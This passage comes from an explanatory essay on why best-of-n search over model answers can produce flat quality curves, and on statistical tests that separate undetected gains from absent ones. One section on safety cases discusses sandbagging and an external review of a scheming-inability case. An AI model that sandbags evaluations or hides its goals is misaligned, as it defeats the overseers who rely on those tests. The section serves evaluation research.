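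They use an invented character, Ms. Rosy, to illustrate the mistake of reading too much into a null result. A researcher tests whether an average is above 12, with a standard error of 0.2. The sample average is 12.3, just below the 12.4 needed for significance, and Ms. Rosy concludes that the true average is no more than 12.1. If the true average were 12.1, the sample average would exceed 12.3 only 16% of the time, so her claim has a severity of only 0.16. A result this low would be normal even if the true average were slightly above 12.1. But the same result is good evidence that the true average is no more than 13, a claim with a severity above 0.999.

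Unlike power, which is fixed before the study, severity depends on the actual result. In the same example, the claim that the average is at most 12.2 has a severity of 0.31 if the sample average is 12.3 and 0.69 if it is 12.1, although both results are null.

Applying this to Ahmed and Elafifi's reported intervals for 32 answers gives approximately:

| Claim about the gain, in the judge's points | Severity, open-ended requests | Severity, long answers |
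|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| At most 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| At most 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| At most 0.5 | Above 0.99 | 0.93 |

Both the open-ended requests and the long answers gave null results, but only the result for open-ended requests is good evidence against a measured gain of more than 0.3 points. Neither result supports the claim that voting adds less than a tenth of a point.

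The table reports gains in the judge's points, but the argument needs a limit on the gain in true quality. Scores from the essay judges discussed earlier rose by roughly 0.2 to 0.8 points for each point of quality. If this judge compressed the scale as much, a measured gain of 0.3 could correspond to a true gain of between 0.4 and 1.5. If the answers were already above the judge's ceiling, the measured result would set no limit on the true gain.

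Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that their check of the judge against human ratings covered the full range of quality. The third premise needs evidence from the narrow band in which the open-ended answers lie. The judge did register a large drop in quality when they raised the temperature, but a judge that already scores answers near the top of its scale could register a drop and still miss an improvement.

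### Whether the search was a fair sample

A study can satisfy the first three premises and still provide little evidence about search in general. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is about one testing configuration unless it specifies how the researchers drew out the ability. The paper cites Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, which observed that models that fail when asked directly, without tools, often succeed with a better setup.

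Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that their sample was narrow. They tried to make the answers more varied only by raising the temperature, not by asking for different approaches in the prompt or using sampling methods designed to add variety without losing coherence. Their evidence that larger models also give similar answers comes from 20 prompts and one seven-billion-parameter model, and they did not measure the quality of its answers. A cautious reader would therefore limit the conclusion to voting among ordinary samples from small models, which is close to the paper's own practical advice.

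This problem remains even when grading is easy. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on tasks that depend mainly on knowing facts, where taste matters much less than it does for a story. The experiments made models reason longer by raising an effort setting, allowing up to 4,096 tokens of thinking, or appending the word "Wait" up to 12 times to make the model continue. A flat result from these methods does not show whether drawing many separate answers and choosing well among them would help.

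No study can try every kind of search, so the fourth premise can only be more or less plausible. It becomes more plausible when researchers try selectors that fail in different ways and get the same result. Extrapolating a single curve to larger budgets is much riskier, because selectors that look identical with a few drafts can diverge with more.

### Can anything refute the hidden-gain view?

Critics can reply that blaming the grader is too easy, because whatever a study finds, a believer in hidden gains can say that a better grader would have found more. This attitude fails a minimal standard from Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2019), that a claim has not passed a severe test if nobody has done much that could have refuted it.

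The criticism is fair when the claim is only that some grader, somewhere, would see a gain. It does not apply to a specific claim, for example that a judge cannot distinguish an answer that deserves an 8 from one that deserves a 9, and that search has been turning eights into nines. This version makes several predictions:

- The judge will show no preference when someone improves an answer from 8 to 9 in a known way.
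- Graders who have shown that they can recognize such improvements will prefer the answers from search.
- The measured gain will shrink as first drafts approach the judge's limit, even if the drafts remain equally varied.
- Where the work has consequences, the versions from search will do better.

If the judge reliably prefers the improved answers but its scores still show no benefit from search, its ceiling doesn't explain the flat curve. If other graders proven to detect such improvements show no benefit either, search probably produces no gain of that size. The claim that another grader would reveal a gain is then untestable unless it specifies what that grader would detect.

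The earlier calculation shows how much such a check can change the conclusion. Before the study, there was a 40% chance that the grader could not detect a gain. A null result raises this to 55%, since a grader that can't detect gains produces more null results. If a test then shows that the grader can detect a gain, the probability that there was one falls from 32% to 10%. If the test shows that it can't, the probability returns to its starting value of 50%, because the study could not have revealed a gain. Blaming the grader can therefore at most restore the starting probability, so a null result is never evidence for a hidden gain.

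A grader ceiling would explain why the weaker base model showed a larger gain under Ahmed and Elafifi's judge, but so would their own theory, because that model's answers were also more varied.

People who think that search cannot help can likewise dismiss any measured gain, since it might come from the judge's bias toward long or confident answers. They, too, should say in advance which result would change their minds.

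### Does a gain count if no judge can detect it?

A better grader might not exist. If even the best readers could see no difference between two versions of a story, it is unclear what calling one better would mean.

One position is that quality depends on informed judgment. A ghost story, for example, is written for its effect on readers, so a new version is no better than the old one if qualified readers with unlimited time would never prefer it in a side-by-side comparison. Today's grades can still be wrong on this view. A tired recruiter who overlooks a good letter has made a mistake, because the same recruiter would notice its strengths on a better day. The view rules out only gains that no qualified judge would detect under ideal conditions.

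The other position ties quality to later outcomes. Most individual trials of streptokinase could not establish its benefit, yet patients who received it were more likely to live. The drug had this benefit before anyone pooled the results and detected it. On this view, a cover letter that gets more interviews is better, even if no recruiter could say why or pick it out in advance.

Experienced lawyers might rate two legal briefs as equal even though, across thousands of similar cases, one kind wins 55% of the time and the other 50%. This seems to clearly favor the outcome view, since a client would be foolish to ignore the difference. Defenders of informed judgment can reasonably answer that a lawyer who knows these figures is better informed and would now prefer the kind that wins more often, and that the ruling is itself a judgment by a qualified reader. But in giving these answers, they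 concede that a panel reading the briefs beforehand could have missed a real gain.

The example also raises problems for the outcome view. One win is weak evidence of a better brief, because the facts of the case may have decided it. Detecting a five-point difference in win rates with 80% power would take about 1,560 cases for each kind of brief. A brief can also win by misleading the court. Similarly, in the persuasion experiments, the methods that changed more opinions also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. So someone has to decide which outcome matters, which is again a judgment about quality.

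Suppose nobody can tell two wines apart, not even trained tasters who compare them blind as often as they like. On the informed-judgment view, the natural answer is that neither tastes better, because a chemical difference that no drinker can notice doesn't improve the flavor. On the outcome view, one wine could still be better, but only if the difference had some effect, such as making that wine keep for ten more years. Without such an effect, there is no gain on either view.

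In the wine example, tasters may be unable to tell the first wine from the second, or the second from the third, but still be able to tell the first from the third. Two undetectable steps would then add up to a detectable improvement. Search could work the same way if going from 8 drafts to 16 makes no noticeable difference but going from 1 to 1,000 does. Anyone who ties quality to judgment should therefore count an undetectable step as an improvement when it is part of a detectable one.

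For most of the work people ask of models, its purpose determines which position applies. The pharmacist wants an interview, so the natural test of her letter, provided it is honest, is whether it gets interviews. A story is for its readers, so a change that no reader could notice adds nothing. Neither position supports claiming a gain that would make no difference to any qualified judge or to any outcome that matters. A useful claim about a hidden gain therefore means that the graders in a particular study missed it, and that a better judge or a later outcome could reveal it.

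### Who has the burden of proof in a safety case

A safety case is a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Some rest on inability, meaning that the model lacks the skills needed to cause serious harm. For example, a developer might argue that a model writes poor plans for cyberattacks and that more search would not help, because experts gave plans chosen from many drafts the same grades as first drafts. Such plans have no answer key, so this is the same inference from a flat curve to an absent capability, but with higher stakes.

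In most research on search, whoever says that search helps has to prove it. Altman and Bland accept a similar rule for new medical treatments, but they question whether absence of evidence can justify inaction when public health is at risk. The developer is in the second situation, because it claims that a capability is absent and other people may suffer if it is wrong. A 10% chance that search improves cover letters may be too small to justify paying for 16 drafts, but a 10% chance that it improves a plan that could shut down a hospital would still be worrying.

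Official guidance in Europe also places the burden on the developer. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Developers of the most capable models who follow it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable. They must include a safety margin that allows for tests that failed to draw out a model's full abilities and for improvements after the assessment. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The code specifically mentions the computing resources available when a model is in use.

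The code's appendix on testing calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, which means drawing out as much of a model's ability as possible. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), this effort should match what potential misusers could do, for example by adjusting the computation used at test time. The institute found that developers report some such adjustments, including results that count the best of five attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that good elicitation helps testers avoid underestimating models and supports claims about risk thresholds. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes strong elicitation and safety margins in an example framework for developers.

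An outside review shows how hard it is to meet this burden. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind based much of the argument on the model's poor performance in tests of stealth and situational awareness.

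The reviewers asked whether these results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the same question behind the belief calculation. They declined to publish numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. The gap between these two claims corresponds to the fourth premise.

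Barrett and colleagues also could not tell whether the safety case covered the model alone or the model with tools, memory and other supporting software. They noted that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Sandbagging would particularly weaken an argument from a flat curve, because writing more drafts will not reveal the ability of a model that underperforms in every one. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used it for such a decision or meant it as research.

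A safety case only needs to show that search is unlikely to add enough to make the model dangerous. Developers can fairly object to a stricter standard, because nobody can prove that search adds nothing, and a critic can always imagine a cleverer search. Suppose a model's attack plans are 20 points of true quality below the dangerous level, and the experts' grades put the gain from search at no more than 5 points. If their grades rise by 0.4 points for each point of true quality, the true gain could be as large as 12.5 points, which is too little to reach the dangerous level. If their grades rise by only 0.2 points, the true gain could be 25 points, and the argument fails. The developer therefore has to know how much its graders' scores rise with true quality at the relevant level.

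Critics also need to show that their doubts are credible, because the method Barrett and colleagues used aims to rule out only credible doubts that could change the conclusion. The mere possibility that a future search could do far better is not enough to reject a safety case. But there is credible doubt if nobody has tested the grader on plans near the dangerous level, or if the evaluation allowed five attempts when an attacker could make 5,000.

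A flat curve also gets less reassuring over time, as selectors improve and computation gets cheaper. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI developers for writing safety cases after building a system, to explain why it does not display dangerous capabilities, whereas older safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. Barrett and colleagues ask how long a safety case remains valid, and point out that developers are trying to build some of the abilities whose absence the case relies on. For a claim about search, a developer could state in advance that the case lapses if users get a much larger budget than the one tested, or if a new selector recovers much more of the available gain on similar tasks.

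## Tests that separate an undetected gain from an absent one

Researchers who get a flat curve can often narrow down the cause with a few more tests, most of which reuse the drafts they already have. Each test checks only some of the four explanations, so it makes sense to start with the ones that take the least work and use the results to decide which more demanding one to run.

### The smallest gain a study would have noticed

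The quickest check needs only the published error bars. A study's detection limit, the true gain that it has an 80% chance of finding significant, is about 2.8 standard errors. The measured gain must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold so that noise pushes the measurement below it only one time in five.

A 95% confidence interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so anyone can work out the limit from a published interval. The table gives this limit for three results from Ahmed and Elafifi.

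| Result | 95% interval for the gain | Standard error | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests, 64 answers | 0.05 to 0.44 points | 0.10 | 0.28 points |
| Long answers, 32 answers | −0.26 to 0.60 points | 0.22 | 0.61 points |
| Mathematics, 32 answers | 4.0 to 13.0 percentage points | 2.3 | 6.4 percentage points |

The measured gain of 8.5 percentage points in mathematics was well above the detection limit. The 0.24-point gain on open-ended requests was statistically significant but below the limit. If the true gain was 0.24 points, the study had only about a 67% chance of detecting it. Reducing the limit to 0.1 points would take about 930 open-ended requests instead of 120.

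Few studies report their detection limits, but *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, gives one for each benchmark. The limits range from 0.008 to 0.087, so an improvement that is obvious on one benchmark could be undetectable on another.

A high detection limit means that noise alone could have hidden a gain. If the limit is low, noise can't explain why the test missed a gain of that size in the judge's points, but a grader ceiling or compressed scores could still have hidden a real improvement.

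### Turning a null result into an upper bound

An equivalence test can show that a gain is probably smaller than a stated amount. The researcher sets a margin before the study, such as half a point, and runs two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a gain of half a point or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a loss that large. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

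Ahmed and Elafifi declared no margin, but their results for 32 answers can illustrate the test. The 90% interval is roughly −0.01 to 0.31 points for open-ended requests and −0.19 to 0.53 for long answers. With a margin of 0.5 points, the open-ended requests would pass and the long answers would narrowly fail. With a margin of 0.3, both would fail. Researchers have to set the margin before they see the interval, because afterward they can always choose one that passes.

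Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning such a test when the true difference is zero:

prompts needed = (2.49 × standard deviation of the differences / margin)²

The interval for open-ended requests implies that the differences between the two systems' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.06 points. If the true gain is zero, ruling out a gain of 0.2 points would take about 175 prompts, and ruling out 0.1 would take about 700. If the true gain is 0.1, ruling out 0.2 would also take about 700, because the true gain is again 0.1 below the gain being ruled out.

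Singh describes this as the sample size for 80% power, which is true of each one-sided test, but the chance that both succeed is only about 60%. A researcher who wants only an upper limit on the gain from search can run the upper test alone and keep 80% power.

Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to run with fewer resources, was as good as the original. None of the claims was based on a numerical margin set in advance.

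Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model differed by only 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong and 8.5% went from wrong to right. Search could similarly improve letters for experienced pharmacists and harm those for new graduates. Researchers can look for this by counting the prompts where scores rose and those where they fell. They also need to grade some unchanged letters twice, because grading noise alone will change many scores.

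A very poor grader can make an equivalence test easier to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three judge models on machine-learning research proposals. The newer version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, so 86% of pairs were tied. If a researcher used this judge to measure gains from search, most score differences would be exactly zero, the confidence interval would be very narrow, and even a strict equivalence test would probably pass. A tight upper bound on the gain is therefore meaningful only if the grader can detect improvements of the relevant size.

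### Showing the grader a known improvement

An expert can test this directly by making one improvement to a letter from the pool, such as replacing a cliché about teamwork with an account of a dosing error that the pharmacist caught and mentioned in the request. Other experts compare the two versions without knowing which is which, to confirm that the edit helped and estimate by how much. The measuring grader then judges both versions in the study's format.

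The letters should be about as good as the ones search has to choose among. Chakrabarty's group in effect ran this test with original and professionally edited paragraphs, and GPT-4o usually picked the version people liked less.

The result can also show how much the grader compresses its scores. If the experts value the average edit at half a point and the judge's scores rise by 0.1, its scores reflect only a fifth of the improvement. An upper bound of 0.31 points on the gain measured by the judge then allows a true gain of up to about 1.5 points.

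Estimating this slope precisely takes many edited pairs. If the judge's score differences vary as much as in Ahmed and Elafifi's study, even 400 pairs would leave the slope uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. Checking whether the grader picks the better version takes fewer pairs. By the earlier formula for win rates, about 87 give an 80% chance of distinguishing 65% accuracy from guessing.

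The test should also include pairs that differ in style but not in quality. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used equivalence tests to check that such pairs were equal in quality. Three people rated each pair on a five-point scale, with 3 meaning equal quality. All eight tests, with 250 pairs each, passed with a margin of 0.30, and all the average ratings were within 0.06 of 3. A grader that consistently favors one side of such pairs has a bias that could hide or exaggerate a gain.

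If the grader reliably prefers the edited letters, the curve is probably flat because the pool contains no better letters or the selector fails to pick them.

The researcher can run the same test on the selector. If the selector can't distinguish an edited letter from the original, it probably misses better letters in the pool too. The researcher can also add a confident claim about a qualification the pharmacist does not hold. If the selector scores that version higher, it may be rewarding such flaws during the search.

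Planted differences can mislead when they are more obvious than the real ones. Zhang and Yang found that a newer Gemma judge was stricter than the old one by 0.30 standard deviations on a constructed set of proposals, but by only 0.11 on ordinary ones, where the interval included zero. The kind of work also matters, since the Mistral judge that gave most proposals the same score could still distinguish between pieces of code. A grader that detects the removal of a cliché may miss a better structure, so the planted edits should resemble the changes that search makes.

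### Having experts choose from the pool

Researchers can replace the automated selector with people to find out whether the pool contains a better letter than the first draft. One panel reads all 16 letters for each request and chooses the best. A second panel compares that letter with a random one from the same pool, without knowing which is which.

The second panel has to consist of different people, because the first panel's choice is partly luck and its members would tend to remember why they liked the letter they chose.

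In the earlier recruiter example, if one expert has a reliability of 0.20, the average of three has a reliability of 0.43 by the Spearman–Brown formula. A first panel of three experts would choose letters about 0.58 points better than average. If the second panel also has three members, about 30 requests are enough to detect this gain, but the first panel has to provide 1,440 readings (30 requests × 16 letters × 3 experts).

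A clear preference for the experts' choices shows that the pool does contain better letters, at least for readers like those on the panels. The second panel can also judge the letter chosen by the automated selector. If the experts' choice beats a random letter but the selector's does not, the selector is the problem. If the selector's choice also beats a random letter, the original measuring grader probably missed a real gain.

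A null result is harder to interpret. The letters may be equally good, or the experts may be unable to tell which are better. Adding a few deliberately improved letters to the pools would help distinguish these cases. If the experts reliably choose the improved letters but their other choices are no better than chance, the ordinary drafts probably contain few differences as large as the added improvements.

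A preference can also come from a taste the two panels share. If both like long letters, the first will choose long ones and the second will approve, even if the recruiters who receive them prefer shorter ones. The second panel should therefore resemble the intended readers as closely as possible.

### Correcting a judge with expert labels

Experts can also check a sample of the judge's verdicts so that a researcher can estimate its errors and correct the result. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the oldest method is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978:

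corrected pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It passes 60% of the single drafts and 66% of the letters from search. The formula gives corrected rates of (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 50% for the single drafts and (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 60% for search, which raises the gain from six points to ten.

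That result is this precise only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems. If experts label 100 good and 100 bad letters, each corrected pass rate has a 95% margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Under the shared-rates assumption, most of this error cancels when the researcher subtracts one pass rate from the other, leaving a margin of about two points. But if the researcher has to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each system, with 200 labels for each, the margin is about 12 points, which is more than the gain itself. As the earlier example of near misses showed, search may well change the judge's error rates.

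Lee and colleagues found that the correction removed most of the bias in win rates from Chatbot Arena. But for all seven judges they examined there, using the human labels directly would have given a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to make the correction worthwhile.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is the correction described earlier, in which experts grade a random sample. For a gain from search, it is:

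corrected gain = judge's average gain on all prompts + average of (expert's gain − judge's gain) on the labeled prompts

Arawjo gives a simulated example of a hidden gain. A student adds rules for plain writing to a system that gives feedback on practice job interviews. A judge gives the old and new feedback for 60 sessions scores out of 25. The new feedback is truly 1.5 points better but also shorter, and the judge rewards length. The average gain in the judge's scores is −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The student then labels both versions for 15 randomly chosen sessions, without knowing which version is which. Using these labels to correct the judge's scores gives a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

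The judge's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.83 with the student's, so an ordinary agreement check would have raised no concern. But in Arawjo's other simulations, uncorrected scores from judges with agreement of 0.80 to 0.90 on rating scales were the most likely to produce false gains.

PPI makes the judge's result consistent with the experts' view, so it cannot reveal an improvement that the experts miss. The experts must label a random sample of the study's own letters, and a paired comparison requires labels for both systems' letters on the same requests. Tuning the judge's instructions on those labels would make the judge look more accurate than it is. Arawjo recommends 30 or more labels for each system and sets the minimum at 15.

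How much the judge helps depends on its correlation with the experts. With 50 expert labels, 1,000 judged items and a correlation of ρ:

effective number of labels = 50 / (1 − ρ² × 0.95)

When measuring the gain from search, the relevant correlation is between the judge's and the experts' score differences for the same prompt. The within-prompt correlations from Landesberg's tests are a rough guide. GPT-5's correlation of 0.27 would make 50 labels worth about 54, and GPT-5.2's correlation of 0.70 would make them worth about 94. A judge that cannot distinguish between similar letters therefore saves almost no expert work. (The earlier limit of a factor of two on these savings applies to judges that make as many errors as the system they grade.)

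### Which correction to use

Lee and colleagues favor the Rogan–Gladen formula because it still works when the labeled letters are better or worse, on average, than the ones in the study, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPI can be biased in that case. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen formula when the labeled sample is random.

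Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using human labels for only a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair. With the Rogan–Gladen formula, the 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they gave almost no information. They were 0.35 to 0.44 wide with basic PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the best methods. These included a tuned version of PPI, which gives less weight to the judge's verdicts when they are less informative, and the efficient estimator, which uses the labels to estimate how likely a letter is to be good after each verdict. Even an interval 0.27 wide would usually fail to distinguish a true win rate of 60% from 50%.

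Two other methods suit more specific purposes. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a stated limit, while controlling the risk of wrongly declaring that it is. This test could check whether search has produced too many letters with invented qualifications. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range estimated from the expert labels. This adds some bias but makes the estimate less variable, and helps most when labels are scarce.

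| Method | Main condition | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen (Lee and colleagues) | The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the labeled letters and those in the study | Very wide intervals when the judge is weak |
| PPI (Arawjo) | Experts label a random sample of the letters in the study | Saves little when the judge and experts correlate weakly |
| Tuned PPI and the efficient estimator (Chen and colleagues) | Same as PPI | Still needs many labels to detect a small gain |
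| Test of a failure rate (Feng and colleagues) | The judge flags real failures more often than good work | Less likely than PPI to detect that a system is good enough |
| Restricted error rates (Shen and colleagues) | The plausible range contains the judge's true error rates | Biased if the range is wrong |

For a new study of search, some form of PPI is usually better because the researcher can pick the labeled letters at random. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the only available labels come from an older set of letters.

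### Comparing, repeating and combining verdicts

Changing the judging format is cheaper than collecting expert labels. Showing two letters side by side can reveal differences that are missed when each is scored separately, as Landesberg's test with GPT-5 showed. If the same judge gives flat scores but prefers the letters produced by search in direct comparisons, the scoring scale was probably too coarse. The judge should see each pair in both orders, since it may favor a letter because of its position.

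A judge that produces fewer ties is not necessarily more accurate. Landesberg also broke ties by adding other variables to the scores. The selector then recovered more of the available gain, but the scores became worse at predicting which of two answers was better.

A judge's written comments sometimes contain information that its scores do not. The Mistral judge that gave most proposals the same score still wrote a specific explanation for each one. When Zhang and Yang had it list defects instead, the number it listed distinguished the sound proposals from the flawed ones.

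Repeating a judgment can help if the researcher uses more than the most common verdict. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) points out that single verdicts are noisy. Majority voting handles ties inconsistently and treats a narrow split the same as near-unanimity. The paper's method counts wins, losses and ties, and uses a small set of labeled examples to learn how to interpret the counts. It was more reliable than standard voting on translations and on tests of reward models.

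The probabilities behind a single verdict can also help, as they did in Kwok and colleagues' method. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, consistently worked better than taking the most likely score.

Panels of different judges help less than their size suggests because they often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between nine judges' errors. The number of independent votes is then:

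9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families or instructions did not eliminate the judges' shared errors. Treating 1,000 verdicts on 100 pairs of answers as 1,000 independent observations can therefore make a chance difference look significant. Combining the verdicts on each pair into one observation is safer.

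A panel may also agree unanimously on a wrong verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that vote entropy, a common measure of disagreement, is zero whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong. *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses the judges' comparisons to estimate how sensitive each judge is to differences in quality. This can reduce the influence of a judge that barely distinguishes between letters, but without outside labels it cannot identify a bias that the whole panel shares.

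If a new format reveals a gain, researchers should check it with planted differences or expert labels, because the format may only have made a bias in the judge more visible. If no format shows a gain, the judges may all be unable to distinguish answers above the same level of quality.

### Measuring outcomes instead of opinions

When people use the work, researchers can measure the results. A careers service could randomly assign each job application either the first draft of a cover letter or the version produced by search, then count the interview invitations. As in the persuasion experiments, a grader's rubric or maximum score could not then hide an improvement.

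But outcomes are often very noisy. If 10% of first drafts lead to an interview and search raises this to 12%, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 3,800 applications with each kind of letter. Detecting a rise to 15% would take about 680 of each. One pharmacist couldn't send that many, so the test is practical only for an organization that handles many applications.

If interviews increased but grades stayed flat, the graders would have missed something that affects employers' decisions. That might be a clearer account of the applicant's experience or an invented qualification, so researchers also need to check the letters' claims against each applicant's record. Interview rates can have a ceiling too, because a hospital short of pharmacists may interview every qualified applicant regardless of the letter.

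If the interview rate doesn't rise and the confidence interval is narrow, search probably adds little practical value for these jobs. This doesn't show whether the pool or the selector is responsible.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the results to expect if one explanation accounts for the whole flat curve and the experts can recognize better work. If several causes contribute, the results will be less clear.

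| Test | (1) Nothing better in the pool | (2) Selector misses the better answer | (3) Measuring grader misses the gain | (4) Selector rewards a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection limit and equivalence test | Small upper bound if the study is large enough | Same | High detection limit if noise is the cause; a small but misleading bound if it is a ceiling | Small upper bound on the net gain |
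| Planted improvement, shown to the measuring grader | Detected | Detected | Missed, or scored too low | Detected |
| Planted improvement or flaw, shown to the selector | Improvement detected | Improvement missed | Improvement detected | Flaw scored higher |
| Experts' choice against a random candidate | No preference | Experts' choice wins | Experts' choice wins | Experts' choice wins |
| Selector's choice against a random candidate, judged by experts | No preference | No preference | Selector's choice wins | Better in some respects, worse in others |
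| Correction with expert labels | Still flat | Still flat | Gain appears | Still flat overall |
| Side-by-side or repeated judging | Still flat | Still flat | Gain may appear if noise or coarse scores hid it | Still flat overall |
| Real outcomes | No improvement | No improvement | Improvement, if the hidden gain affects the outcome | Depends on whether the outcome rewards or punishes the flaw |
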